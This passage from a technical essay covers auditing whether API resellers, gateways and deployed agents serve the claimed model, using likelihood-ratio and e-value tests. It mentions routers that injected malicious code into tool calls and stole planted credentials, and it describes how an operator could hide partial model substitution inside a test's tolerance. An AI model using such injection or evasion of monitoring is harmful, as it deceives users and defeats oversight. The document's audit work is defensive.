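- At two resellers, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, which is implausible for such a small model. Their replies were also much farther from the matched profile than the official GPT-5's were from its own. LLMmap may simply have named the nearest entry on its list for a configuration of GPT-5 it had never seen, or the resellers may have used several models.
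- One reseller's GPT-5 mini matched the full GPT-5, which officially costs five times as much. The reseller charged 9% more than the official price of the mini. Unless it had a very cheap source of GPT-5, this substitution would have lost it money.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% at the official service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers had switched off or reduced its reasoning. The three resellers' scores were nearly identical, so a shared cause, such as a common supplier or a setting that all three handled the same way, is more likely than three separate decisions to cheat.

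### Gateways that offer many companies' models

A gateway gives customers access to several companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They first asked each of 24 models 55 questions, twelve times, through the official services. They trained a classifier for each model on features of these replies, such as correctness, length, formatting and the number of reasoning steps listed. They then scored 275 replies per model at each gateway.

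They used a temperature of 0.7 throughout, required a fixed reply format and disabled web search. They also gave the classifiers replies from five models outside the training set, and none was mistaken for a known model. The table shows the share of replies that the classifiers assigned to the claimed model, for the official services and two of the anonymous gateways.

| Claimed model | Official service | Gateway 1 | Gateway 2 |
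|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 13% | 35% |
| o3 | 90% | not offered | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 38% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 47% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 89% | 52% | 82% |

If Gateway 1 sent some requests to GPT-5 in the reference configuration and the rest to a substitute, at most 13.5% (13.1/97.1) went to GPT-5. But if the gateway added a system prompt or shortened the replies, every reply could have come from GPT-5. Lin and colleagues' classifiers rely partly on length and format, which such changes would affect.

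At Gateway 1, the classifiers recognized each model in 63% of its replies or fewer. This included the nano models, which are already so cheap that substituting them would save little. This suggests that something affected the whole gateway, though GPT-5's much lower score may have an additional cause. At Gateway 2, only GPT-5 and o3 fell below 78%. That result is more consistent with selective substitution, but also with a limit on reasoning that hurts some models more than others. Lin and colleagues say only that gateways may be switching models.

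Differences between honest services can be just as common. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask services for random numbers and strings, because each model's "random" output has its own biases. Their test, IRIS, flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model. They attribute the flags to quantization and to differences in the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. Whether a provider breaks a promise by serving an 8-bit copy depends on what it told its customers.

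### From a difference to deceit

Rejecting the null hypothesis "this is the claimed model in a permitted configuration" shows that a service differs from its reference but not why, as with the flagged Llama endpoints. Only some possible causes involve deceit, and a smaller p-value does not favor one cause over another.

How much a flag says about deceit depends on how often honest operators would also produce it:

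odds of deceit after the flag = odds before × P(flag | deceitful operator) / P(flag | honest operator).

An operator who hasn't noticed a fault in their service counts as honest here. Suppose one operator in ten is deceitful, and a test flags every deceitful operator but also, like IRIS, 14 of every 15 honest ones. A flag then raises the probability of deceit only from 10% to 10.6%.

With the error rates from Zhang and colleagues' trial of LLMmap, the ratio is 0.95/0.03, or about 32, and the probability rises to 78%. But if hidden prompts and other differences caused 30% of honest resellers to fail, the probability would rise only to 26%. Nobody has measured what percentage of honest resellers in the audit failed for such reasons, so we cannot treat the 45.8% failure rate as a rate of fraud.

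Zhang and colleagues word their paper more carefully on this point than its title. They use "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose replies match another model, and they state that this does not establish the operator's intent. They did not contact the resellers during the audit because a warning could have changed the service, so the resellers had no chance to offer an explanation like those from vLLM's engineer or Anthropic.

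An operator's statements to its customers are one kind of further evidence. One of the three resellers openly labelled some of its sources as distilled or degraded versions, and Zhang and colleagues chose only endpoints that it labelled as official. A mismatch at one of these endpoints contradicts a specific statement, which is worse than a mismatch at an endpoint with a vague description. The reseller may still not have known, since its own supplier may have misled it.

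Bills can be checked without a reference policy. Lin and colleagues multiplied each gateway's published prices by the usage it reported and compared the result with the charge. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount, one charged 7.6% too much and one 62.8% too much. An unknown temperature or system prompt cannot explain an overcharge, although a billing error can. For the gateway with the 62.8% overcharge, 90% of GPT-4o replies and 92% of GPT-5 replies were recognized as the claimed model, so a test of outputs alone would have made it look like one of the better services.

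The clearest evidence of intent comes from actions that no honestly configured service would take. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study of 428 model routers, services that pass requests on to other providers. The researchers in that study found malicious code inserted into tool calls and attempts to use credentials they had planted as bait. In one case, someone took money from a wallet the researchers controlled. A verifier can reject an honest explanation for the theft without knowing the sampling settings, but the thief could be an intruder in the router's systems rather than its operator.

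## An agent whose temperature is unknown: the split likelihood ratio test

Wrong sampling settings explained many of the strange benchmark scores that users reported for Kimi K2. A verifier who does not know the operator's temperature cannot rule out the same explanation for a suspicious log. Berger's rule works only for a finite list of temperatures. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2020) proposed a test that handles a whole range of temperatures by comparing the log with the honest policy that fits it best.

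### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a new version of the refund agent can approve a request, ask the customer for details, or escalate. The claimed model gives these three options scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the operator has promised only that the temperature is between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Temperature | Approve | Ask for details | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
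| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |

A verifier who tests the simple null hypothesis that the temperature is 1.0, the middle of the range, can wrongly reject an honest operator. If the operator runs the agent at 1.5, each escalation multiplies the likelihood ratio of temperature 1.5 to temperature 1.0 by 1.65, each request for details by 1.18, and each approval by 0.85. The logarithm of the ratio then grows by an average of 0.028 nats per action (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), so it reaches the 5% rejection threshold of 3.0 nats after about 107 actions.

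### Splitting the log

The split likelihood ratio test has four steps.

1. Divide the log into an estimation half and an evaluation half.
2. Use the estimation half to estimate how the agent behaves. Any method is allowed. Here the estimate is simply the share of each action.
3. Find the honest temperature that makes the actions in the evaluation half most probable.
4. Divide the probability of the evaluation half under the estimated policy by its probability at that temperature. Reject the operator's claim if the ratio exceeds 1/α.

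Written as a formula, with L₀ for the probability that a policy gives to the evaluation half, the ratio is

U = L₀(estimated policy) / max L₀(claimed model at temperature T), with T from 0.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the log has 200 actions and, in each half, the agent approved 55 requests, asked for details 10 times and escalated 35 times. The estimated policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. The average score of the chosen actions is 1.20. An honest agent's expected average is 1.41 at a temperature of 1.5 and higher at lower temperatures, so the best-fitting honest temperature is the upper limit, 1.5. The evaluation half has a log-probability of −92.7 under the estimated policy and −110.8 under the honest policy at 1.5. The difference is 18.2 nats, far above the threshold of 3.0, so the verifier rejects.

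Two halves of a real log would rarely match this closely. If the counts in the estimation half had been 50, 14 and 36, the difference would have been 17.3 nats.

Widening the range of honest temperatures weakens the evidence but does not remove it:

| Honest temperatures | Best fit to the evaluation half | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 only | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| Any | 3.3 | 14.2 |

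No temperature can explain this log. The claimed model scores asking for details above escalating, and temperature never makes a lower-scoring option more probable than a higher-scoring one, yet this agent escalated far more often than it asked for details. With only two options, a substitute model could pass for the claimed model at another temperature, but a third option lets the verifier tell a change of temperature from a change of model.

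An honest agent at temperature 1.5 should pass. In an evaluation half of 200 actions, it might approve 112 requests, ask for details 58 times and escalate 30 times. If the estimation half has the same proportions, the ratio against a fixed temperature of 1.0 is about 350, and the verifier would reject the agent. Against the best temperature in the range, the ratio is 1.00, which is no evidence of deviation.

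### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the operator is honest and runs the agent at a temperature T* in the permitted range.

1. The estimation half fixes the estimated policy before the verifier turns to the evaluation half. Consider the ratio L₀(estimated policy)/L₀(T*). To find its expected value, multiply the ratio for each possible evaluation half by the probability of that half at T*. The denominator cancels, leaving the sum of the probabilities under the estimated policy, which is at most one.
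2. The verifier does not know T* and divides by the largest probability that any honest temperature gives. T* is one of those temperatures, so this divisor is at least L₀(T*), and U is at most the ratio in step 1.
3. The expected value of U is therefore at most one, which makes U an e-value. By Markov's inequality, the false-accusation rate is at most α.

This holds for a log of any length and for any estimate, though a poor estimate reduces the test's power. The proof requires the true policy to be in the null hypothesis, so the guarantee does not cover an operator whose temperature is 1.6 or whose model gives slightly different scores.

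The verifier must not estimate and evaluate on the same data, as an example with a single action shows. An estimate based on that action alone gives it a probability of 1, so the ratio against a known honest policy is 1/p, where p is the action's probability under the honest policy. The ratio's expected value under that policy is p × 1/p summed over the three options, which is 3. This is too large for an e-value, because the estimate overfits the action it is evaluated on.

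The classical likelihood ratio test uses the same data twice and corrects for it. By Wilks' theorem, twice the logarithm of the ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution when the sample is large and the model is regular. The theorem can fail when the true value is at the edge of its permitted range, as a temperature of 1.5 is here. The split test doesn't require these conditions, which is why Wasserman and colleagues call it universal.

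The split test is also conservative. Wasserman and colleagues simulated 200 observations and tested whether they came from one bell curve or a mixture of two. They set α at 10%, but the test almost never wrongly rejected a single curve. A test with a simulated threshold had more power and also kept its error rate under control in this experiment, but there is no proof that it would do so elsewhere.

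### Fitting the temperature of a real log

Statisticians call temperature a nuisance parameter here because it affects the data, but the verifier only wants to know which model is acting. Wasserman and colleagues deal with nuisance parameters by maximizing the likelihood over them, as step 3 of the test does. A verifier who is also unsure about the cutoff for unlikely tokens, for example, can maximize over both settings together.

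A language model assigns new scores at every token, so the verifier needs to run the claimed model over the log and store the scores. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, derives the best-fitting temperature for this case. It is the temperature at which

sum of the scores of the tokens in the text = sum of the scores expected at that temperature.

This extends the comparison between 1.20 and 1.41 in the refund example to scores that change at each step. A computer can solve the equation numerically. If the solution falls outside the honest range, the best honest temperature is the nearest end of the range.

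Mikhaylovskiy tried the method on small and medium-sized open models, using ten texts of 200 tokens at each temperature from nearly 0 to 2.4. When the same model generated and scored the text, most estimates were close to the true temperature, but those at both extremes were systematically wrong. At low temperatures, a model writes the same text whatever the exact setting, so the exact temperature can't be inferred from the text. This does little harm to the split test, because if several temperatures make the log equally probable, the verifier can divide by the probability at any of them.

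A search that misses the maximum is more dangerous, because it makes the divisor too small and the ratio too large, and the guarantee no longer holds. With only one temperature to fit, the verifier can check a fine grid over the whole range to guard against this.

Scoring the text with a different model from the one that wrote it could bias the temperature estimate. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for example, tended to overestimate the temperature of other models' text. For some other pairs of scoring and writing models, the estimate was almost unrelated to the true temperature.

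A temperature estimate inside the honest range is not evidence of honesty either. Mikhaylovskiy used a Qwen3 model to estimate the temperature of human-written text and found averages of 1.06 for Wikipedia articles, 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. A verifier who checked only whether the temperature was between 0.5 and 1.5 would conclude that Qwen3 could have written all of them. A substitute for the refund agent that approves 70% of requests, asks for details in 4% and escalates 26% would also pass this check, because its best-fitting temperature is 1.4. But if the verifier knows the substitute's policy, the log-likelihood ratio against the claimed model at 1.4 grows by 0.22 nats per action and reaches the threshold in about 14 actions.

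### Checking after every action

A verifier who monitors a live agent can avoid setting half the log aside. In the sequential version by Wasserman and colleagues, the verifier predicts each action from the earlier ones, then adds the action to the data for the next prediction. After t actions, the measure of evidence is

M = (product of the probabilities predicted for the t actions) / (largest probability that any single honest temperature gives to all t actions).

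The verifier may check M after every action and reject as soon as it exceeds 1/α. The proof is similar to the one for the split test. If the denominator used the true temperature T*, M would be a running product of fair bets, and Ville's inequality would limit the chance that it ever reaches 1/α. The actual denominator is at least as large, so M is never larger than that product.

The predictions must never give an action zero probability, because M would fall to zero permanently if the agent took that action. Adding one to the count of each option prevents this. Each of the three options then has a predicted probability of one third for the agent's first action, and the predictions approach the observed shares as the log grows.

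On the full log of 110 approvals, 20 requests for details and 70 escalations, the logarithm of M is 31.6, against 18.2 for the split test. The sequential test gains evidence from all 200 actions, but loses some because its early predictions are poor. A verifier who had known the shares in advance would have reached 36.4. If the first 40 actions came in the same proportions, the logarithm of M would already be 4.1, and the verifier could stop there.

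The split test also works when an agent's actions depend on its earlier actions, as long as the verifier can calculate the probability of the evaluation half given the estimation half. For a single long log, it is easiest to estimate on the earlier part and evaluate on the later part, because a policy gives the probability of each action given its past. The reverse order would require the probability of early actions given later ones, which is usually impractical to calculate. If the log consists of independent conversations, the verifier can assign whole conversations to either half.

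### The price of splitting

The split test's guarantee comes with a loss of power, because the test evaluates only part of the data, its estimated policy contains errors, and Markov's inequality often overstates the chance of a false accusation. Statisticians measure this loss by the size of the test's confidence set. The set contains every parameter value that the test would not reject, so a weaker test produces a larger set.

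Wasserman and colleagues calculated the split test's confidence set for n observations of d independent, normally distributed variables with unknown means. The set is a ball, and for large d its squared radius is about four times that of the classical test's confidence set. The squared radius is proportional to 1/n, so the split test needs about four times as much data for the same precision.

Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing*, studied ways to reduce the loss. One is cross-fitting, in which the verifier computes the ratio, swaps the roles of the two halves, computes it again and averages the two results. Another is to split the data at random many times and average all the ratios. An average of e-values is an e-value, so neither method needs a stricter threshold. Averaging also makes the verdict depend less on a lucky or unlucky split. Their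 formulas give these squared radii at α = 5%, as multiples of the classical one:

| Method | One parameter | Very many parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One even split | 4.2 | 4 |
| One split in the best proportion | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average over many random splits | 3.0 | 1.5 |

In simulations reported in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, the classical test had the most power, followed by averaging over many splits, then cross-fitting, then a single split. With one parameter, cross-fitting had nearly as much power as averaging over many splits and took much less computation.

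The best proportion depends on how much the verifier has to estimate. The formula from Dunn and colleagues puts about 73% of the data in the evaluation part for one parameter, and about half for very many parameters. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio*, studied the power of tests of composite null hypotheses rather than the size of confidence sets. In their simulations, an even split worked well with few parameters, and an evaluation part of less than half worked better with many. In both papers, the estimation part should be larger when the estimate is more complicated. A verifier who suspects one particular substitute and can run it needs no estimation part, because the alternative policy is already fixed.

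These losses are constant factors, so more data can make up for them. Shi and Drton (2024), in *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models*, studied data in which a small, unknown share of observations comes from a shifted bell curve. Such data resemble the outputs an agent would produce if its operator diverted some requests to a substitute. As the sample grows, the split test can detect smaller amounts of contamination, and this detectable amount shrinks at the same rate as it does for the classical test. Shi and Drton describe this as surprising because earlier work had found the split test highly conservative.

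Another way to gain power is to randomize the threshold. Zhang, Ekvall and Molstad (2025), in *Universal inference for variance components*, use a rule they credit to Ramdas and Manole (2023). The verifier draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if U exceeds V/α instead of 1/α. The probability of rejection for a given U is αU, capped at 1, so the false-accusation rate is still at most α times the expected value of U. With α at 5%, a U of 10 never leads to rejection under the original rule but does half the time under this one.

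Randomization adds power without weakening the test's error guarantee, but it is awkward in an audit. Two verifiers with the same log and the same ratio could reach opposite verdicts, and a verifier who dislikes the result could secretly draw another random number. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on a public source for the number. Even then, an operator accused on a ratio of 10 could fairly object that the log alone did not justify the accusation.

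### A better divisor

The split test divides by the honest policy that fits the log best, which the verifier chooses after seeing the log. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, prove that a different divisor always does at least as well. For any null hypothesis and any fixed alternative policy Q, they show that there is one best e-value, which they call the numeraire. If X* is the numeraire and X is any other e-value, then

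expected value of X/X* under Q ≤ 1.

So no other e-value's logarithm grows faster on average when the agent follows Q. The term "numeraire" comes from finance, where no other investment can be expected to beat the numeraire portfolio when investors measure returns against it.

In ordinary cases, the numeraire is a likelihood ratio Q/P*, where P* is the distribution closest to Q in Kullback-Leibler divergence within a null hypothesis enlarged to include mixtures of honest distributions. The verifier can find P* before seeing the evaluation data.

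When an agent deviates only by running at too high a temperature, P* is easy to identify. Larsson and colleagues analyze a one-parameter family of distributions that includes policies differing only in temperature. If the deviating agent runs at 2.0 and the highest honest temperature is 1.5, P* is the policy at 1.5. The likelihood ratio between those two policies has an expected value of exactly 1 at 1.5, 0.97 at 1.0 and 0.92 at 0.5, so it is an e-value for every honest temperature. Its logarithm grows by 0.0080 nats per action, and it takes about 376 actions to reach the threshold. A verifier who knew that the honest temperature was 1.0 would need about 45. Most of this difference comes from not knowing the temperature, and no better test can remove that part.

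For a given estimated policy Q, the numeraire is at least as large as the split test's statistic on every possible log. Both have the same numerator, but the split test divides by the largest probability that any honest policy gives to the log, while the numeraire divides by the probability under P*. Because P* is a mixture of honest policies or a limit of such mixtures, its probability for the log cannot exceed that maximum. Larsson and colleagues show that universal inference is inadmissible, meaning that another test is never worse and sometimes better.

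The numeraire's gain depends on how flexible the null hypothesis is. For the log with 55 approvals, 10 requests for details and 35 escalations, the best-fitting honest temperature is 1.5, which is also the temperature of P*, so both tests give 18.2 nats.

If the operator may choose a new temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 for every request, the split test must use the most favorable temperature for each action, which is 0.5 for every approval and 1.5 for everything else. No fixed policy behaves like this. These choices make the divisor so large that the logarithm of the ratio falls from 18.2 to −5.6, and the test no longer provides evidence against the substitute.

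The numeraire still divides by the policy at 1.5. Each approval contributes a factor of 0.98, each request for details 0.35 and each escalation 2.36. The expected factor is 1 at a temperature of 1.5, 0.95 at 1.0 and 0.93 at 0.5, and it stays below 1 at the temperatures in between. Because it never exceeds 1 at an honest temperature, the product is a valid e-value even if the operator picks a different honest temperature for every request. A list of fixed policies does not cover an operator who alternates between even two honest temperatures. For this log, the logarithm of the product is still 18.2.

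The drawback is that P* can be hard to find. Wasserman and colleagues had already described a version of their test that uses P* for certain null hypotheses, but they noted that many more routines exist for finding the maximum likelihood than for finding P*. When temperature is the only unknown, the verifier can guess P* and check the guess by plotting the expected factor over the honest range of temperatures to see that it never exceeds 1. Saha and Ramdas extended only the numeraire to references with small errors, because the numeraire always dominates universal inference.

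### When the system prompt is unknown

Suppose the operator discloses the temperature but not the system prompt. To treat the prompt as a nuisance parameter, the verifier would have to divide by the probability of the log under the prompt that makes it most probable, and nobody can search every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens, and unlike temperatures, they have no natural order.

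A computer search may miss the prompt that gives the highest likelihood. Dividing by the likelihood under the best prompt found could then lead to a false accusation against an honest operator whose actual prompt the search missed. Wasserman and colleagues show that dividing by any upper bound on the maximum keeps the guarantee, because a larger divisor only makes the ratio smaller.

It is hard to find an upper bound that leaves the test some power. Every probability is at most 1, but dividing by 1 gives a ratio that can never exceed 1, so the test could never reject. A useful bound needs a limit on how much a prompt can raise the probabilities. Suppose the verifier could establish that, at any honest temperature, no permitted prompt raises the probability of any action by more than a tenth of its value without the prompt. Over 100 actions, the best prompt could then raise the log-probability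 by at most 100 × log 1.1, or 9.5 nats. This would reduce the evidence in the refund example from 18.2 to 8.6 nats, which is still enough to reject. If prompts could raise probabilities by a fifth, the reduction would be 18.2 nats, leaving no evidence.

Real prompts can do much more than that. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched automatically for short prompts that steer models such as Llama-7B and Falcon-40B. More than 97% of the time, it found at most ten tokens that, when added to a Wikipedia passage, made the model produce the correct next token. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely one.

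*Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost certainly. Suppose the refund agent is controllable, so that for every possible log, some prompt makes the agent produce exactly that log. For each log, the null hypothesis then contains a distribution that puts all its probability on that log. An e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of these distributions, and that expected value is the e-value of the distribution's only log. No log can therefore have an e-value above 1, so the verifier can never gather evidence against the null hypothesis. Larsson and colleagues use a similar null hypothesis as an extreme example.

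A limit on the length of the prompt weakens this argument. A log of 1,000 choices among three options can take about 10⁴⁷⁷ forms, far more than the number of 50-token prompts, so short prompts can dictate almost none of these logs. But a short prompt could still hide a substitute by instructing the claimed model to escalate about a third of requests and rarely ask for details. If the model followed this instruction accurately, its choices would have the same distribution as the substitute's, and no number of refund requests would distinguish the two. If it followed the instruction only roughly, a long log could reveal the difference, but the verifier would have to know how closely the best such prompt can match the substitute's distribution.

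An operator who may change the prompt between requests can produce any log while using the claimed model throughout, by switching among three prompts: always approve, always ask for details and always escalate. Larsson and colleagues extend an earlier result to give the general rule for a finite list of distributions: an e-value can be expected to gain evidence against a substitute only if the substitute's distribution is not a mixture of those on the list.

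The claim "this is the named model, with some system prompt" may therefore be impossible to refute from the agent's choices alone. To make it testable, the operator has to narrow it, for example by showing the verifier the prompt or committing to a short list of prompts and a rule for when each applies. The verifier can then search over the listed prompts as well as the honest temperatures, and the guarantee holds again.

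## A reference with a small unspecified error: Huber's truncated likelihood ratio

A verifier who knows the operator's prompt and temperature can still have a slightly wrong reference because of rounding, a software update or an imperfect estimate. No list of configurations covers such an error, because nobody can tell beforehand which probabilities it will raise or lower. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, built a test that assumes only that the error is small.

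### How one rare action can convict an honest agent

Suppose a shop's agent refunds a purchase without asking for a receipt 1% of the time under the reference policy. The reference is slightly off, because the honest agent actually does this 3% of the time. The verifier is worried about a substitute that does it 50% of the time. Each refund without a receipt multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5/0.01 = 50, and every other action multiplies it by 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505.

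The verifier rejects when the ratio reaches 20. The ratio jumps to 50 if the agent's first action is a refund without a receipt, and it reaches 25 if the first such refund is the second action. The verifier therefore wrongly rejects the honest agent within two actions with probability 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%. If the log continues indefinitely, this probability rises to about 7.9%, although the verifier chose a ceiling of 5%. The average factor per action is 0.03 × 50 + 0.97 × 0.505 = 1.99, almost twice the limit of 1 for an e-value.

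An error of two percentage points has such a large effect because the ratio divides by the reference probability. If the reference rate were 0.01%, a single refund would multiply the evidence by 5,000. The same weakness can help a substitute go undetected, since one action that the verifier thought the substitute would almost never take can cancel the evidence from many earlier actions. Huber proposed limiting each factor from above and below so that a few bad observations could not override all the others.

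### The least favorable pair

To find the right limits, Huber widened the null and alternative hypotheses by a total variation distance ε, the verifier's tolerance. He then looked for the honest policy most likely to fail the test and the substitute most likely to pass it. Statisticians call these two the least favorable pair.

The pair is easy to find when there are only two kinds of action. At a tolerance of 0.02, the honest policy closest to the substitute refunds without a receipt 3% of the time, and the substitute closest to the reference does so 48% of the time. The likelihood ratio between them is 0.48/0.03 = 16 for a refund without a receipt and 0.52/0.97 = 0.536 for anything else.

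With more kinds of action, the test keeps the ordinary ratio where it is moderate and cuts it off where it is extreme. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, restate Huber's equations for the upper cut-off c″ and the lower cut-off c′. Rearranged, they are

c″ = (P₁(H) − ε) / (P₀(H) + ε)

c′ = (P₁(L) + ε) / (P₀(L) − ε).

P₀ is the reference and P₁ is the substitute. H contains the actions whose ordinary ratio is above c″, and L contains those whose ratio is below c′. Because H and L depend on the cut-offs c′ and c″, a computer has to search for cut-offs that fit.

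*Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example with four actions. The reference takes each 25% of the time, the substitute takes them 37%, 13%, 25% and 25% of the time, and ε is 0.05. The ordinary ratios are 1.48, 0.52, 1 and 1. Truncation changes the first two to 1.07 and 0.9 and leaves the last two at 1.

The two cut-offs meet at 1 when ε reaches half the distance between the reference and the substitute, or 0.245 in the refund example.

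Below that limit, the truncated ratio is an e-value for every policy within the tolerance. The average factor is highest under the least favorable honest policy, because no other policy within the tolerance produces large factors more often. That highest average is 0.03 × 16 + 0.97 × 0.536 = 1. According to *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026), when a least favorable pair exists, its likelihood ratio is also the e-value whose logarithm grows fastest in the worst case.

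The truncated test needs two refunds without a receipt in the first six actions before it can reject in that time. The protection costs little here, because the substitute is so different from the reference:

| Test | Accuses the honest agent (3%) within six actions | Catches the substitute (50%) within six actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratio | 6.4% | 92% |
| Truncated ratio | 1.2% | 89% |

However long the log, the truncated test's chance of accusing this honest agent stays at about 1.4%.

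### Errors that change from action to action

Huber's sequential test stops when the product of the factors reaches an upper or a lower limit. In *Robust Sequential Testing*, Pham proved that such a test, built on Huber's pair, needs close to the fewest observations possible in the worst case when the hypotheses are close together and the contamination is small. But Huber did not explain how to choose the limits for a given false-accusation rate α. In their work on robust likelihood ratios, Saha and Ramdas turned the truncated ratio into an e-value, so the verifier can reject when the e-value reaches 1/α.

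They take their cut-offs from a narrower set that Huber also studied, in which an honest agent follows the reference with probability 1 − ε and may do anything otherwise. The cut-offs solve

(1 − ε) × [P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″] = 1

(1 − ε) × [P₁(ratio > c′) + c′ × P₀(ratio ≤ c′)] = 1.

For the refund example, the first equation is 0.98 × (0.99 + 0.5/c″) = 1, which gives c″ = 16.44. The second is 0.98 × (0.5 + 0.99c′) = 1, which gives c′ = 0.526. The narrower set only includes rates up to 2.98%, so the honest agent at 3% lies just outside it, and its average factor would be 1.003. To cover every policy within total variation distance ε, Saha and Ramdas divide by a constant:

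factor = truncated ratio / [average truncated ratio under the reference + (c″ − c′)ε].

At worst, an error of size ε moves probability ε from the action with the smallest factor to the action with the largest. This raises the average by at most (c″ − c′)ε, which the divisor already includes. Without an upper cut-off, the increase would have no such limit. In the example, the divisor is 0.685 + 0.318 = 1.003, and the two factors become 16.39 and 0.524. Their average is 1.00 for an honest agent at 3% and 0.68 for one at 1%.

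This argument applies to each action separately, given everything that happened before it. The error can therefore differ from action to action, and even depend on the agent's past actions, as long as each action's probabilities stay within ε of the reference. The running product remains a valid measure of evidence, and the verifier can check it after every action. The verifier doesn't need to know when the operator updated its software or how busy its servers were. The verifier can also set a different ε for each situation, as long as they set it before seeing the action.

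### When the temperature is unknown too

The method also works when the verifier starts with a whole set of honest policies, each of which may be slightly wrong. Saha and Ramdas first find the policy P* that the numeraire uses as its divisor. They truncate the ratio between the substitute and P*, then divide by

(largest average truncated ratio under any honest policy) + (c″ − c′)ε.

The agent in this example approves requests, asks for details or escalates, at an unknown temperature between 0.5 and 1.5. The substitute approves 55% of requests, asks for details on 10% and escalates 35%. For this substitute, P* is the claimed model at temperature 1.5, and the ordinary factors are 0.98 for an approval, 0.35 for a request for details and 2.36 for an escalation. With ε = 0.02, the cut-offs are 0.417 and 2.07. The average truncated ratio is largest at temperature 1.5, where it is 0.978, so the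 divisor is 0.978 + 0.033 = 1.011. The final factors, in the same order, are 0.97, 0.41 and 2.05.

On the evaluation log of 55 approvals, 10 requests for details and 35 escalations, the log evidence falls by 3.8 nats, from 18.2 to 14.4. In return, the verifier is protected against an error of two percentage points in each action, as well as against a temperature that may change with every request.

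For a single temperature, the largest average is easy to find when the substitute lies beyond one end of the honest range. Saha and Ramdas prove that, in one-parameter families of this kind, it then occurs at P*. In other cases, they suggest approximating it by simulation over a grid of honest policies. Missing the maximum removes the guarantee, as it does in the split test's search for the best temperature.

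### How fast the evidence grows

Saha and Ramdas also limit how much slower their evidence grows than the best possible robust test's. In the worst case, the loss per action is at most

2ε(log c″ − log c′) + log(1 + 2ε(c″ − c′)).

The bound is loose in the refund example, where it allows a loss of up to 0.63 of about 1.01 nats per action, but the actual loss is about 0.0003. As ε shrinks to zero, the growth rate approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the substitute and the reference, which is the best rate a verifier with a perfect reference can achieve. For composite nulls, the limit is the divergence from the closest honest policy, provided a further condition holds, as it does in the temperature example.

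The simulations use numbers drawn from bell curves instead of an agent's actions, with a mean of 0 for the reference and 1 for the substitute. When 1% of the reference data came from a very wide distribution, evidence from the robust test did not grow, while evidence from the ordinary test swung erratically. When the data came from the substitute without any errors, the growth of evidence from the robust test approached that of the ordinary test as ε decreased. Each result averages only ten runs, too few to estimate a false-accusation rate of 5%, so support for that rate comes from the proof.

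A test based on a least favorable pair can be slow to reject when the substitute is easier to detect than the worst one. Saha and Ramdas (2026) simulated an agent whose frequencies for the four actions above were 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%. The test based on the least favorable pair needed an average of 195 actions to reject at a threshold of 20. Their new test, which estimates the agent's policy from its earlier actions and uses that estimate to truncate the ratio, needed 98. A test given the agent's policy in advance needed 53.

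The new test does not require the verifier to name a substitute, and it eventually rejects any fixed policy outside the tolerance, including that of an honest operator whose error is slightly larger than ε. The test built for one distant substitute tolerates larger errors. Its factors are 16.39 and 0.524, so evidence against an honest agent tends to build up only if the agent refunds without a receipt more than about 19% of the time. At rates between 3% and 19%, the verifier loses the 5% guarantee, but a false accusation is not certain.

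### What the tolerance hides

If an agent's policy lies within the tolerance, no e-value is expected to show growing evidence against it. The average factor is at most one for such an agent, so the average logarithm of the factor is at most zero, because the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average.

Detection is possible but slow when a deviation is just outside the tolerance. The table uses the earlier example of a simple agent that escalates 20% of requests and a substitute that escalates 40%. The verifier knows the substitute exactly and widens only the null hypothesis, which is the case for which the 2026 paper gives the best e-value.

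| Tolerance ε | Highest honest escalation rate | Approximate number of actions to reach an e-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 29 |
| 0.02 | 22% | 37 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 55 |
| 0.10 | 30% | 133 |
| 0.15 | 35% | 556 |
| 0.19 | 39% | 14,000 |
| 0.20 | 40% | never |

The number of actions required grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance that remains after subtracting ε. Raising the tolerance from 0.10 to 0.15 halves that distance and so roughly quadruples the number required. Saha and Ramdas prove an upper limit of this form for their test, with an extra term that grows very slowly as the remaining distance shrinks.

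An operator can exploit the tolerance. At ε = 0.02, it could send 10% of requests to the substitute, which would raise the overall escalation rate to 22%. The verifier would never detect the substitution from these choices.

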